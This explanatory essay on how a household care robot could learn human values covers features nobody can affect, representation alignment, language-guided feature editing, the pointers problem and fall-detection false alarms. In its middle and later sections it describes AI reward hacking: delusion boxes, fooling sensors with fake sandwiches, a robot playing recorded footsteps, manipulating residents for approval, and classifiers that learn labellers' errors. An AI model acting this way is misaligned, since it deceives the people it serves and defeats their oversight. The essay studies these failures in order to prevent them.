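de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that people care about far more than their actions could ever reveal. He doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had the chance to show this by running away from one. His example differs slightly from the fall that nobody can affect, since he could act if a scorpion turned up. For a machine that learns from his behaviour the result is the same, because it never sees a choice in which the feature makes a difference.

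He calls this the value generalization problem and expects it to grow as machines become more capable. A program that picks songs needs to know only its listener's taste in music, and it can guess much of that from the tastes of similar people. Guessing from similar people works less well for highly personal situations and fails for events that have never happened. A machine powerful enough to cause or prevent an unprecedented catastrophe would need to know what people would think of that catastrophe.

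His remedy is to infer values from other values. Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid the flu, so someone who knows the second fact can predict the first. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome $o$ as its value in itself, $r(o)$, plus the difference that the person expects it to make to other outcomes:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

The impact of $o$ on an outcome $x$ is the expected value of $x$ happening or not if $o$ occurs, minus that expected value if $o$ doesn't occur. Suppose the robot has learned from residents' visits to the doctor that they value lasting injury at −100. The residents believe that someone left on the floor has a 30% chance of lasting injury and that anyone else has a 1% chance. The impact of being left there is then $-30 - (-1) = -29$. The robot can calculate this even if it has never seen anyone respond to a fall.

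This avoids the cancellation by tying the unknown weight to weights that behaviour reveals. A program using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might infer from Miriam's visit to the clinic that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and keep booking appointments after the flu had died out.

The remedy works only for the part of a feature's value that comes from its consequences. Most people would think it worse for someone who cannot be saved to die frightened than to die calm. Her fear may have little effect on what happens afterwards, in which case nearly all of the difference in value lies in $r(o)$, which the formula takes as given. Behaviour in other situations may help, since people comfort the frightened when they can, but the robot must then assume that fear matters as much in this situation as in those.

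A machine can also infer the wrong basic values from a person's actions. Miriam may have been vaccinated to protect her grandmother or because her employer insisted. De Font-Reaulx cites a large body of neuroscience that explains motivation by calculations of expected value. This is evidence that people weigh consequences, but it doesn't show that a machine could recover enough of their basic values and beliefs to predict the rest. He proposes a formula but reports no experiment. He also leaves open what a machine should do when a value rests on a false belief, as when someone smokes because he thinks it's harmless.

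### When the robot lacks the feature

The robot can't do any of these calculations if it has no feature for a person lying on the floor. Bobu and colleagues, who argue for aligning robots' representations with people's, point out that people give demonstrations based on their own representation, while the robot interprets them through its own. If the two differ, the robot may learn the wrong reward from good demonstrations.

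They set four requirements. A robot's representation should capture everything relevant to the task, leave out what is irrelevant, take people little effort to teach, and be open to explanation. They combine the first three in a measure of alignment between the robot's representation $\phi_R$ and the person's, $\phi_H$:

$$\psi(\phi_R, \phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{\mathbf{s}} \left\| F^\top \phi_R(\mathbf{o}_R) - \phi_H(\mathbf{o}_H) \right\|^2 - \lambda \dim(\Phi_R)$$

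Here $\mathbf{o}_R$ and $\mathbf{o}_H$ are the robot's and the person's observations of the same sequence of events $\mathbf{s}$. The matrix $F$ maps the robot's representation to an estimate of the person's, and the first term penalizes the error. $F$ can only rescale and add the robot's numbers, so that people need to supply few examples. The last term penalizes size. If residents represent the fall and nothing in the robot's representation varies with it, no choice of $F$ can recover it.

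But $\phi_H$ is the representation people use to carry out or judge the task, and Bobu and colleagues cite evidence that people often ignore what is irrelevant to a task. A resident concentrating on a full cup might overlook the person in the next room, and a robot that matched her representation perfectly would overlook that person too. Designers would do better to ask what residents attend to when they judge how the whole afternoon went. After reviewing more than 100 papers, Bobu and colleagues conclude that building more structure into a representation improves alignment but always takes more human effort.

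A robot can sometimes discover for itself that it lacks a feature. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) has it estimate how well its known features explain what a person does. Suppose that someone pushes a robot arm aside so that it won't carry coffee over a laptop. The robot works out the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the real one. As Lourenço and colleagues write it, its confidence is

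$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u_H\|^2 - \|u_H^*\|^2\right)},$$

where $u_H$ is the real push, $u_H^*$ is the smallest sufficient one, $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the arm can act, and $\lambda$ reflects how much people dislike effort. Take $k = 7$, $\lambda = 1$ and a push whose squared size is 4. A robot that knows about distance from the laptop might find that it takes a push of squared size 3.9 to have the same effect, which gives a confidence of 35. If it knows only the height above the table, a sideways push changes nothing that it tracks. The smallest sufficient push is then no push at all, and the confidence is below 1.

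*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) adds a way for the robot to learn the missing feature. When its confidence falls below a threshold, the robot asks for "feature traces", in which a person moves the arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, the person starts above the laptop and moves outwards. The robot trains a small neural network to give a lower value to each later point on the trace. An average trace in the study had 39 points, which yield 741 ordered pairs, so even a few traces provide a lot of training data. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the original correction to learn the weight.

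They tested this on a real robot arm with six features, such as keeping a cup upright and staying away from a person. With ten traces, the learned values matched the true ones closely for most features but less closely for one that discouraged passing between two objects. They also compared the method with a neural network that learned the reward from whole demonstrations. The feature-based rewards were closer to the true ones at every amount of data, even though the demonstrations contained more points.

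In a further study, 12 people taught three features to a simulated arm. The features they taught were much closer in accuracy to an expert's than to an untrained network's, and rewards built on them were still better than those learned from an expert's demonstrations. All 12 had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach, so the study doesn't show that people can teach something they have noticed only vaguely. Bobu and colleagues also doubt that people would know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort.

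Residents could use traces to teach the robot how far it is from a person on the floor, but not whether someone has fallen, because moving the robot doesn't change that. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) extends the method by letting people move objects as well as the robot. A healthy resident could then teach the robot about people on the floor by lying down in the doorway and getting up again, but she could hardly teach it to recognize a broken hip by acting one out.

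Detection can also fail. Bobu and Peng (2022) warn in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* that a robot may mistake clumsiness for a missing feature, or the reverse. It may also explain a correction by the wrong feature. For example, if a resident drags the robot back to the open door, a robot that tracks distance from the kitchen may conclude that she wants it to keep away from the kitchen. It would be confident in that explanation, so it would never ask. The mistake would come to light only through varied corrections that no single wrong feature could explain.

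Sometimes the robot has the feature but has learned it badly. In an example from Lourenço and colleagues, a vase stood on the laptop throughout training, so when the two are in different places, the robot can't tell which to avoid. They propose using people's corrections to work out which object the feature depends on, then extending the old training data to new positions. If the robot treated every such failure as a missing feature, it would accumulate near-duplicates of features it already has.

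### Telling the robot in words

A resident who drags the robot back to the door could also say what is wrong. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that turns such remarks into changes to a robot's list of features. A language model first checks whether the existing features cover the remark and, if they don't, names a new one and writes the code to compute it. It then tries to infer the broader intention behind the remark and widens features to match, for instance from laptops to all electronics. Finally, it removes features that seem irrelevant.

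FLEX and three alternatives, all using GPT-4o, were tested on seven small navigation problems. FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst. On the problem that needed all three kinds of edit, it scored 0.99, compared with 0.83 for a system that could only remove features from a long list, 0.78 for a single open-ended request to the language model, and 0.69 for a system that could only add features. In longer tests with a simulated arm, FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it as the objects on the table changed, while the alternatives got worse as they received more corrections.

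Twelve people then typed their own corrections. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only system on three of five questions, and higher than the remove-only system on one. But the researchers had told them what to prefer and shown them the ideal trajectory next to the robot's, so each correction described a visible difference between two movements. If the robot can't help the person on the floor, its ideal trajectory may be the same as its real one, and a resident who followed the same procedure would have nothing to correct.

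In a house with a telephone, FLEX's widening step could be useful. If a resident said "Don't leave her lying there!", the step might produce a feature for people who need help, which would also cover someone unconscious in an armchair. The removal step is risky because the language model judges each feature's relevance in light of the latest remark. A later complaint about coffee on the carpet could lead it to remove the feature for people who need help. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing* also acknowledges that the system handles widely shared preferences but fails on personal or surprising ones.

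FLEX uses words to learn which features matter but learns their weights from demonstrations. If none of the demonstrators could affect the fall, the weight on falls cancels as before, so the robot has a feature for falls but can't learn from the demonstrations how bad they are.

Other recent systems start from a given list of features and use language to pick out the ones that matter. *Masked IRL* (2025) has a language model mark which parts of the robot's state matter for an instruction, so that the learned reward doesn't depend on the rest. Its simulated preferences concerned five features, such as a mug's angle and its distance from a person's face. When the reward model was given the instruction without this marking, it still picked up accidental patterns in the demonstrations.

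In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot looks for features that people's demonstrations have left unclear. If people care about a feature and can control it, they keep it much the same in every demonstration, so wide variation in a feature suggests that they haven't shown what they want. The robot then describes its uncertainty in words and asks for demonstrations that address it. It recovered the reward significantly better with these targeted questions than with random ones.

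This test would give misleading results for a feature that nobody can affect, such as whether someone falls. If falls happen on some days and not others, the feature varies widely, and the robot will ask for demonstrations that nobody can give. If nobody has fallen during any demonstration, the feature never varies, and the test can't distinguish this from people carefully keeping it constant. The robot would have to check whether the demonstrators could have changed the feature.

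So far, this work has shown that a language model can turn a hint into a usable feature and sort a list of candidates, but not that a robot will come up with an important feature that nobody has mentioned or indicated through a correction.

### Learning from what people find similar

People can also reveal how they see the world by judging which things are alike. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tests whether a machine that shares those judgements learns people's values faster and does less harm while learning. If someone scolds such a machine for stealing sweets, it should also become warier of other kinds of theft.

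Their learning programs estimate the score of an untried action from the scores of similar ones. In the simplest case there are two known actions with scores $y_0$ and $y_1$, and the new action is equally similar to both. The estimate is

$$\hat y = \frac{c^g\,(y_0 + y_1)}{\sigma^2 + c^p},$$

where $c^g$ is the similarity of the new action to the known ones, $c^p$ is the similarity between those two, and $\sigma^2$ is an action's similarity to itself. Suppose that residents have given −3 to ignoring a cry for help and −3 to leaving a bleeding child alone. Let $c^p$ be 0.5 and $\sigma^2$ be 1. A robot that sees rolling past a silent person on the floor as fairly similar to both, at 0.6, predicts −2.4. One that sees little resemblance, at 0.1, predicts −0.4 and will probably roll past.

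In more than 2,300 simulated runs, Wynn and colleagues corrupted the similarities by varying amounts. The closer the corrupted similarities were to the true ones, the more reward the programs earned on average (correlations of 0.65 to 0.75 across three learning methods) and the fewer immoral actions they took (correlations of −0.70 to −0.80). Past a certain level of corruption, the programs did worse using the similarities than ignoring them. These results are partly built into the simulations, because the researchers calculated the "true" similarities from the moral scores that the programs had to learn.

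The tests with human data avoid this. People rated the morality of 50 short descriptions of actions and, separately, how similar the actions were. Each program took its similarities from a language model, learned from feedback on 25 actions for up to 1,000 steps, and then chose among the other 25 without feedback. Programs whose similarities were closer to people's did better in both phases. The result held for most of ten kinds of judgement, including honesty and fairness. The exception was judgements of how difficult an action is, for which human-like similarities gave no significant advantage on new actions. When the score was the number of letters in the description, human-like similarities were not the best.

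The effect was much weaker when nine chatbots chose the actions themselves. The correlation between human-like similarities and reward was only 0.1, probably because the chatbots had already learned what people approve of and took hardly any immoral actions. The raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States, and the researchers averaged their scores, so the experiment provides little evidence about households whose members disagree.

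### Asking about situations instead of actions

Every feature that people taught in the robot experiments above depends on where the arm or its load goes, and Wynn and colleagues used only descriptions of actions. None of these studies tested a feature that no one controls. But people can rate situations as well as actions. A resident can say how bad it is that someone is lying on the floor, or how similar that is to someone lying ill in bed, without choosing anything.

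She can also compare two situations that no action connects. The fall cancelled out because it was the same in all the options, but a questionnaire can offer options in which it differs. For example, she might choose between an afternoon with a fall and a cup that arrives on time, and one with no fall but a late cup. If she found them equally good when the cup was five minutes late, and each minute of delay subtracts 1 point, the fall would have a weight of −5. Real residents would more likely say that no delay could compare to a fall, from which the robot could learn that the weight is large but not how large. They may also answer less carefully than they act, because their answers have no consequences for them.

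But the robot has to ask about the right things. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a method that directs people's attention to unclear features when asking which of two trajectories they prefer. If both trajectories begin with the same person on the floor and neither helps her, the fall again cancels out of the comparison, so the designers would have to vary the starting scene as well as the robot's movements.

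The table shows what each kind of evidence could reveal about a feature that nobody can affect. The entries are inferences from how the methods work.

| Evidence | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Nothing directly, but something about the feature's consequences if people act on those elsewhere |
| Corrections | Nothing about its weight, and the robot may credit them to some other feature |
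| Similarity judgements | Which familiar situations it resembles, but not how bad those are |
| Ratings and comparisons of situations | Whether it is good or bad, and roughly how much |
| Statements | That it matters and why, if somebody thinks to mention it |

Of the kinds of evidence discussed here, only statements can both introduce and explain a feature the designers had not thought of. A resident might tell the robot something it could not have learned from anything she had done around the house: that if she were dying and nobody could reach her in time, she would want her daughter to know afterwards whether she had been in pain.

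## How can an agent value what it cannot observe?

A robot cannot observe whether a dying woman is in pain, but it can estimate her pain from her face, her breathing and what she says. It also has to infer facts that seem easy to see. A camera image of someone in an armchair usually means that someone is sitting there, but a photograph taped over the lens could produce the same image.

Suppose someone wants a robot to put an apricot on a plate. She watches the plate through a camera, and whenever she sees an apricot, she presses a button that rewards the robot. As long as fetching an apricot is the only way to get her to press, it makes no difference whether the robot learns to want apricots or button presses. It matters once the robot can print a picture of an apricot or press the button itself. The arrangement is less reliable with a more capable robot, which has more such options.

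Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call this the problem of "generalizable environmental goals", which are goals about the agent's surroundings rather than its sensory data. In their example, a system learns to provide lunch from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when there is food in the room. A fake sandwich of the right weight could fool all three. Designers can add sensors that are harder to fool, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that this would be enough for a highly capable system. They would prefer a system that gives a low score to fooling every sensor at once, even if it knows how.

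### Scoring sensations or scoring states

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied an extreme case in which an agent can use a "delusion box" to modify its own inputs however it likes. According to *delusion box*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, they argue that many simple agents would use it. The clearest example is an agent that chooses whatever it predicts will bring the most reward. If the highest possible reward is 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, a box that always shows the highest reward gives a total discounted reward of 10. Working without the box for 0.6 per step gives only 6, so the agent enters the box regardless of what happens outside.

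This argument applies to agents that plan to maximize the reward they will receive, but training a robot with rewards does not necessarily produce such an agent. A robot that has learned to carry cups may carry them without considering its own wiring.

Designers can avoid the delusion box by having the agent score predicted states of its world model instead of predicted sensations. The plan "enter the box" then scores badly if the model predicts that the person in the house will still be on the floor, however pleasant the images in the box would be.

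This depends on the agent's model of the world being right. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. A robot that mistakes a fallen person for a rolled-up rug will leave her there, even if its goal is about her rather than about what its camera records.

The designers also have to say which states are good. Taylor and colleagues suggest starting from a state $G$ in which there is certainly a sandwich in the room, and scoring any other state $S$ by its distance from $G$:

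$$U(S) = -\lVert \phi(S) - \phi(G) \rVert^2$$

$\phi$ represents a state with a short set of numbers. In state A, the system has put a real sandwich in the room. In state B, it has put a picture in front of the camera and a rock on the scale, and tricked the person into pressing the button. The two states produce the same observations now, but moving the camera would reveal the picture. So if designers train $\phi$ to predict future observations under various actions, $\phi$ will probably distinguish A from B.

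In state C, the system has plugged itself into a delusion box that simulates the consequences of every action. All its future observations will match those in state A, so $\phi$ may represent the two states identically. Taylor and colleagues suggest looking at the past too. Just before C, the system could still have backed out and seen that there was no sandwich, so $\phi$ should place that earlier state far from A, say at a distance of 10. If designers prevent $\phi$ from changing by more than 1 per step, C must be at least 9 away from A. But this limit only delays the problem, since the representation could still drift to A over the next ten steps. Taylor and colleagues say the idea needs more work.

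Training on prediction has a related weakness, even without a delusion box. If the woman dies alone and her pain leaves no trace, no later observation depends on it, so a representation trained only to predict observations need not distinguish a painful death from a painless one.

### What the labels leave open

A second way to pick out good states is to train a classifier on labelled examples. *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes this approach for a system that learns to build bridges. The system first learns a world model purely by prediction. Separately, it learns a classifier that uses states of the model, rather than camera images, to determine whether each state contains a properly built bridge. If the system considers playing itself a video of a bridge, the classifier should reject the plan because no bridge would have been built.

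Because people supplied the labels, a classifier can learn to predict what they would mark as hurt instead of detecting injury. Suppose they label 1,000 scenes from the house as "resident hurt" or "resident well" and get three wrong. A classifier that detects injury will match 997 of the labels, while one that predicts the labellers' markings will match all 1,000. Adding examples of deception does not help, because the second classifier will match those labels too. The designers could rule it out only by giving the same scene two opposite labels.

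A preference for simpler rules might still favour the intended classifier, especially if mistakes are rare, but the labels alone don't guarantee it. *Stable Pointers to Value II* suggests having people judge the system's hypotheses as well as its examples. One way is to ask about imaginary houses that contain no labellers. If someone in such a house has broken her hip, she is hurt even though nobody has labelled her as hurt. But to ask such questions, the system has to explain its model in terms people understand, which is itself a hard problem.

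An agent can also manipulate people. If it judges plans by its present goal, it has no reason to tamper with that goal, because a plan to do so would score badly. But if the goal is for residents to like its plans, it can do well by changing what they like. An alternative is for the agent to seek approval for each action instead of planning for long-run approval. It would then have less reason to influence the residents' opinions, but it might also lose much of the benefit of planning ahead.

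### Whose picture of the world?

All these proposals assume that the robot's model contains what people care about. Some alignment researchers doubt this, and call the difficulty "the pointers problem". Their argument starts from how people represent the world.

People mostly care about things such as other people, injuries and friendships, not patterns of light on their retinas. In a person's picture of the world, the things she cares about are latent variables, quantities that she doesn't observe directly but that explain what she does observe. She cares about their actual values, not only her estimates. If her father is lying on the floor, her belief that he is well doesn't make the situation good. People even write wills, though they won't be able to check whether anyone follows them.

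People also care about far more than they think about. Suppose that, by someone's standard, the goodness of the world is the sum of separate contributions, one from each person's well-being. To choose between two actions, she needs to compare only the contributions that her choice would change. She can therefore care about a stranger whose well-being she never estimates.

A robot that wants to help her has to find the quantities in its own model that correspond to hers. There may not be any, and her behaviour may not reveal what they are. Let $x$ be 1 if her father is on the floor and 0 otherwise, and let $u(x) = -100x$ be how good that is by her standard. She hears some sound $o$ and takes some action $a$. A robot could explain her choices equally well by supposing that she cares only about sounds and actions, scored by

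$$\tilde u(o,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[u(x) \mid o,a\right].$$

Suppose she thinks the chance of a fall is 30% after a thud followed by silence and 1% after a thud followed by footsteps. The robot can then suppose that she loses 30 points when she hears silence and 1 point when she hears footsteps. This rule predicts her everyday choices perfectly. But if the robot has a loudspeaker and follows the same rule, it will play a recording of footsteps after every thud, for a gain of 29 points, even though the recording doesn't help her father.

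Her everyday choices don't rule this out because they never involved a recording. If she learned about the loudspeaker and went to check on her father anyway, a robot that considered her beliefs could conclude that she cared about him rather than the sound.

Asking her to rank possible afternoons has a similar problem. She can't inspect every detail, so the robot shows her pictures. Unless it already knows that falls matter, it has no reason to include a picture of the bedroom floor, and she may give the same rank to two afternoons that differ in whether her father fell. If a picture shows him on the floor, she will rank that afternoon low, and the robot may learn to prefer afternoons in which falls don't appear in the pictures. Showing her a list of actions instead would avoid rewarding the robot for good pictures, but she would have to predict each action's effects, and she may do that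 less accurately than the robot.

### Deferring to a better model

This seems to leave the robot with a bad choice. If it uses her picture of the world, it inherits her mistakes, but if it uses its own, the things she cares about may be missing. It can look for the best translation between the two, but even the best translation may be poor, and a robot that always accepts it will sometimes pursue the wrong thing without warning.

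A more promising response starts from what the resident would count as a better model. People often trust someone else's judgement about a latent variable more than their own. A patient may think a psychiatrist is better than he is at judging how depressed he is, even if he couldn't follow her reasoning. Similarly, the resident could come to trust a radar sensor that measures breathing through a closed door. By her own standards, the sensor's estimate has to track whether her father is breathing. It isn't enough for the estimate to agree with hers, because the robot could achieve that by persuading her.

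She can test the sensor only where she can find out the answer another way, so she must assume that it works equally well elsewhere. That assumption is reasonable for a breathing sensor in the next room, but it is a much bigger one for a system that is supposed to measure contentment.

Capable language models are good evidence that a machine can learn human concepts without anyone defining them mathematically. Asked to pass the butter, such a model can identify the butter on the table, and it doesn't take the request as a demand to make the diner say that he has butter. Some people conclude that these models have already solved the problem, but an agent can understand a concept without acting on it. An agent that has learned to seek button presses may know exactly what the person pressing the button wants and still give her something with a defect she won't notice until later. Its designers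 need a way to connect its training to the concept it has learned. In the household tests described earlier, models likewise knew about hazards that they failed to act on.

Others doubt that people care about anything beyond appearances. People who are deceived about a friend's happiness feel fine, and they might want the friend to be happy only because they expect to find out if the friend isn't. That may explain some concern for the truth, but it doesn't explain why people write wills, since they won't be alive to see the results. Even if this explanation were right about some people, a designer would still need to know which residents would accept the recorded footsteps, and most would presumably refuse.

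### When the model changes

An agent can also lose track of its goal by learning. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose designers define its goal in terms of the states or objects in its ontology, the model it uses to predict the results of its actions. If the agent replaces this model with a better one, its goal may no longer be well defined, and it has to resolve this before it can plan. De Blanc argues that agents need a definite procedure for doing so.

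Suppose the robot's first model has a single variable for whether somebody is on the floor, and the robot's goal is to keep that variable at zero. An update replaces the model with one that tracks the position of each joint, muscle tension and breathing. The new model predicts falls much better, but it doesn't contain the variable used in the goal. The robot can no longer calculate whether it is meeting its goal, even though it hasn't learned that the goal was mistaken.

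*Stable Pointers to Value II* points out that the classifier approach offers a partial remedy. The designers can keep the original labelled scenes, run them through the new model, and retrain the classifier. This works if the labelled scenes cover the distinctions that the new model introduces. If everyone on the floor in the original scenes was hurt, the new classifier may respond either to lying down or to signs of injury. Somebody would then have to make a new judgement about a resident who is exercising on a mat, because the original labels don't settle that case.

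A better model can also split something people care about into several parts. Some psychologists think depression is a set of symptoms, such as poor sleep and low mood, that reinforce one another, rather than a single hidden cause of those symptoms. A system that represented each symptom and the links between them might have no variable for depression. It could still help a patient, perhaps better than a system that had one, but it would have to work out which changes in his symptoms he would count as recovery, and bring those about rather than just convince him that he had recovered.

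Sometimes nothing corresponds to the old concept. Suppose a resident wants the ghosts of her ancestors to be happy, and there are no ghosts. If the wish stands alone, the robot can plausibly ignore it or humour her with little effort. But if she also believes that she should be honest and fulfil her duties to her family because the ghosts want her to, learning that there are none would unsettle those beliefs too. She might not trust her first reaction, and might want time and advice before deciding what still mattered to her. A robot that predicted that reaction and adopted it at once would be acting on a judgement she did not yet accept.

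### Feedback from people who see only part

Even when people and a machine share the relevant concepts, people may be wrong about what the machine has done. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought the hand was holding it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites this case and later work in which language models misled people who had too little time or expertise to check the models' answers and programs.

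Their proposal is to credit feedback to what the person believed had happened. If she praised the hand because she thought it was holding the ball, the machine should learn that holding the ball is good. To make this precise, they assume, as inverse reinforcement learning usually does, that a person judges a course of events $\tau$ by a weighted sum of its features, with weights $\theta_i$. Write $f_i(\tau)$ for how strongly feature $i$ is really present and $b_i(\tau)$ for how strongly she believes it is. Then

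$$\text{true score} = \sum_i \theta_i f_i(\tau), \qquad \text{her rating} = \sum_i \theta_i b_i(\tau).$$

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator rates four blocks of computer code. She cares about security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity, but she doesn't notice a vulnerability in one of the blocks. The example doesn't specify weights, so suppose that they are −10 for a vulnerability, −4 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 3 for validity, and that she is right about the other three blocks.

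| Block | Features she believes it has | Features she misses | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 syntax error, 1 validity | none | −1 |
| B | 1 simplicity, 1 validity | none | 4 |
| C | 3 syntax error, 2 validity | none | −6 |
| D | 1 validity | 1 vulnerability | 3 |

A machine that treats her ratings as accurate can work out the weights of the other three features from blocks A to C. Block D is valid but has a vulnerability, and she gave it 3 points, which is what validity alone would earn. The machine concludes that vulnerabilities have a weight of zero, and may then write code with many of them.

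A machine that has access to her beliefs reaches a different conclusion. She never thought any block had a vulnerability, so the weight she gives vulnerabilities doesn't affect her ratings. The ratings are compatible with any weight, even one that means she likes vulnerabilities. This machine also can't tell what the weight is, but it can recognize this and ask.

Another block, E, is valid and has a vulnerability that she does notice. She rates it −7, so the weight on a vulnerability must be −10, and the machine can correct the score of block D from 3 to −7. A machine that ignores her beliefs has two blocks with identical features but ratings of 3 and −7. If it fits the data by least squares, it estimates a score of −2 for both and a weight of −5, half the true figure.

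Lang and Forré prove a general condition under which this works. The person's ratings determine the true score of every possible course of events if scaling and adding the lists of feature strengths she believes in can produce the true list for each one. The robot can therefore learn how bad an unnoticed fall is from her rating of a fall she noticed. Even when she mistakes a rug for her father and rates the afternoon as terrible, the robot can learn from her rating how bad she thinks a fall is, provided it knows about the mistake.

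Assumptions can sometimes settle what ratings leave undetermined. Suppose a resident hears a fall and thinks it equally likely to have been in the bathroom or the hall. A rating of −20 means only that the two weights average −20, so −40 for the bathroom and 0 for the hall would fit. If the designers assume that she minds both equally, each weight must be −20. Lang and Forré give a similar example with a robot hand and a button on a small grid. The evaluator sees the grid from below, so she can't distinguish some mirror-image positions. The ratings become sufficient once the learner assumes that the evaluator doesn't care whether the scene is mirrored.

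The main obstacle in practice is knowing what a person believes. Lang and Forré acknowledge that designers don't have a list of the features people use. They prove that a substitute list can serve if it is rich enough to reproduce both the person's features and her beliefs about them, and if her ratings still determine what she values. But a richer list leaves at least as much uncertainty about her values as her own list would, so designers may need more ratings or stronger assumptions.

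### Looking inside the model

Lang and Forré suggest that future experiments use a large pretrained model to supply the substitute list. They point to sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of features that people can often interpret. They treat the translation from activity to features as linear, which would let their theorem apply, although standard sparse autoencoders include a non-linear step. If a model's internal activity contained both "the father is on the floor" and "the daughter thinks he is in his armchair", a learner could use the first to predict the true score and the second to interpret her rating.

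Designers might be able to use the same internal features to detect facts that evaluators miss. But a probe, the small separate model described earlier, can make the labelling mistake too. If designers train it on falls that the labellers saw, "somebody has fallen" and "a labeller would say that somebody has fallen" will be both true or both false in nearly every example. The probe could learn either, and high accuracy on more examples of the same kind would not show which it had learned.

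A fair test needs cases in which the truth differs from what a labeller would say, and the designers know the truth. They could stage falls in a room that the labellers can't see, while other sensors give the robot enough evidence to detect them. If a probe trained only on visible falls also detected these, it would probably be responding to the fall and not to what a labeller would say. The designers could test the probe on pain in a similar way, by comparing its output with people's reports of what they feel, when the labellers haven't heard those reports. They couldn't run this test on the dying woman, who can no longer speak, so they would have to rely on results from people who can.

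## When is it better for an agent to perceive less?

Even a probe that passes such a test can raise mostly false alarms in an ordinary house, because falls are rare. Designers who want a robot to perceive little can cite these false alarms and the irrelevant detail that distracts agents in training. They can also argue that a robot that knows a lot about people may manipulate them or invade their privacy, and that something else could notice what matters instead.

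### One real alarm in 22

Suppose somebody has fallen in 1 of every 1,000 observations, and the robot's detector catches 95% of falls but also flags 2% of the observations without one. Then 100,000 observations include 100 falls, of which the detector catches 95. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 observations without a fall. Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are real, or about 1 in 22.

Whether the robot should call for help at every alarm depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $M$ be the cost of missing a fall, compared with calling, and let $F$ be the cost of calling when nobody has fallen. If falls have probability $p$, and the detector flags a fraction $s$ of falls and a fraction $f$ of everything else, calling at every alarm is better than never calling when

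$$p\,s\,M > (1-p)\,f\,F.$$

With these figures, $M$ has to be more than 21 times $F$. In the earlier telephone example, calling gained 85 points if somebody had fallen and lost 5 if nobody had, so $M$ was only 17 times $F$. Over 100,000 observations, a robot that called at every alarm would gain 8,075 points from the real falls and lose 9,990 on the false alarms, so it would do better without the detector. If the robot lost 20 points instead of 10 for each step that somebody lay on the floor, $M$ would rise to 175 and calling at every alarm would be worthwhile.

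False alarms can also make the real ones less useful. A neighbour who has come over 21 times for nothing may not come the next time. *A Comparative Overview of Technological Advances in Fall Detection Systems* reports that false alarms lead users and caregivers to distrust fall detectors.

This is a good argument against calling at every alarm, but a weaker one against detecting falls. Even if only 1 alarm in 22 is real, a fall is about 45 times as likely after an alarm as before it, which is a good reason to turn the camera. If the robot loses 1 point for each second look, and the look always shows whether someone has fallen, it loses 2,093 points by looking and still gains 8,075. The robot can also consult the detector only when a fall is already more likely, such as after a thud. If 1 thud in 10 comes from a fall, and the detector is as accurate after thuds as at other times, 84% of its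 alarms after thuds will be real.

The second look has to add new information, because a resident exercising on a mat could fool the same detector twice. *Vision–Floor Sensor Fusion for Non-Wearable Indoor Fall Detection* describes a laboratory test of a system that combined a camera with force sensors in the floor. The system raised 2 false alarms in 80 trials of everyday activities, both when people deliberately lay down fast.

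A fall detector that performs well in the laboratory can still give mostly false alarms when falls are rare. *A Comparative Overview* cites a system that caught 99.05% of falls and ignored 99.68% of other events under controlled conditions. If one in 1,000 observations were a fall, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real.

Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, tested a system that used depth cameras on the ceilings of rooms in a Japanese care home for people with Parkinson's disease and related disorders. Two researchers reviewed 6,272 hours of video and counted 74 falls. The system had detected 39 of them, and the staff had detected 21. The staff raised no false alarms, but only 45.3% of the system's alerts were correct, which implies about 47 false alarms, or one every five or six days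 in each room.

That may be acceptable in a home where the cameras recorded a fall every three or four days. In the home of someone who falls once a year, the same rate would mean about 66 false alarms a year and a roughly even chance of catching the fall. These figures are rough because all the falls in the study came from six people.

### Does seeing a feature give an agent a reason to change it?

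A robot that can tell how its owner feels might try to change her feelings to suit its reward. The causal influence diagrams that showed when a fact could be worth knowing also show when an agent could have a reason to influence something. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. An agent has one for a feature $X$ if, under every best policy $\pi^*$, there is a decision $d$ for which

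$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\mathcal{U} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\right].$$

The right side is the total utility the agent expects, given what it observes, $\mathrm{pa}^D$. On the left, $X$ takes the value it would have had under decision $d$, but the decision's other effects stay the same. If the two sides differ, the agent's influence on $X$ affects its utility. This is possible in a diagram exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility.

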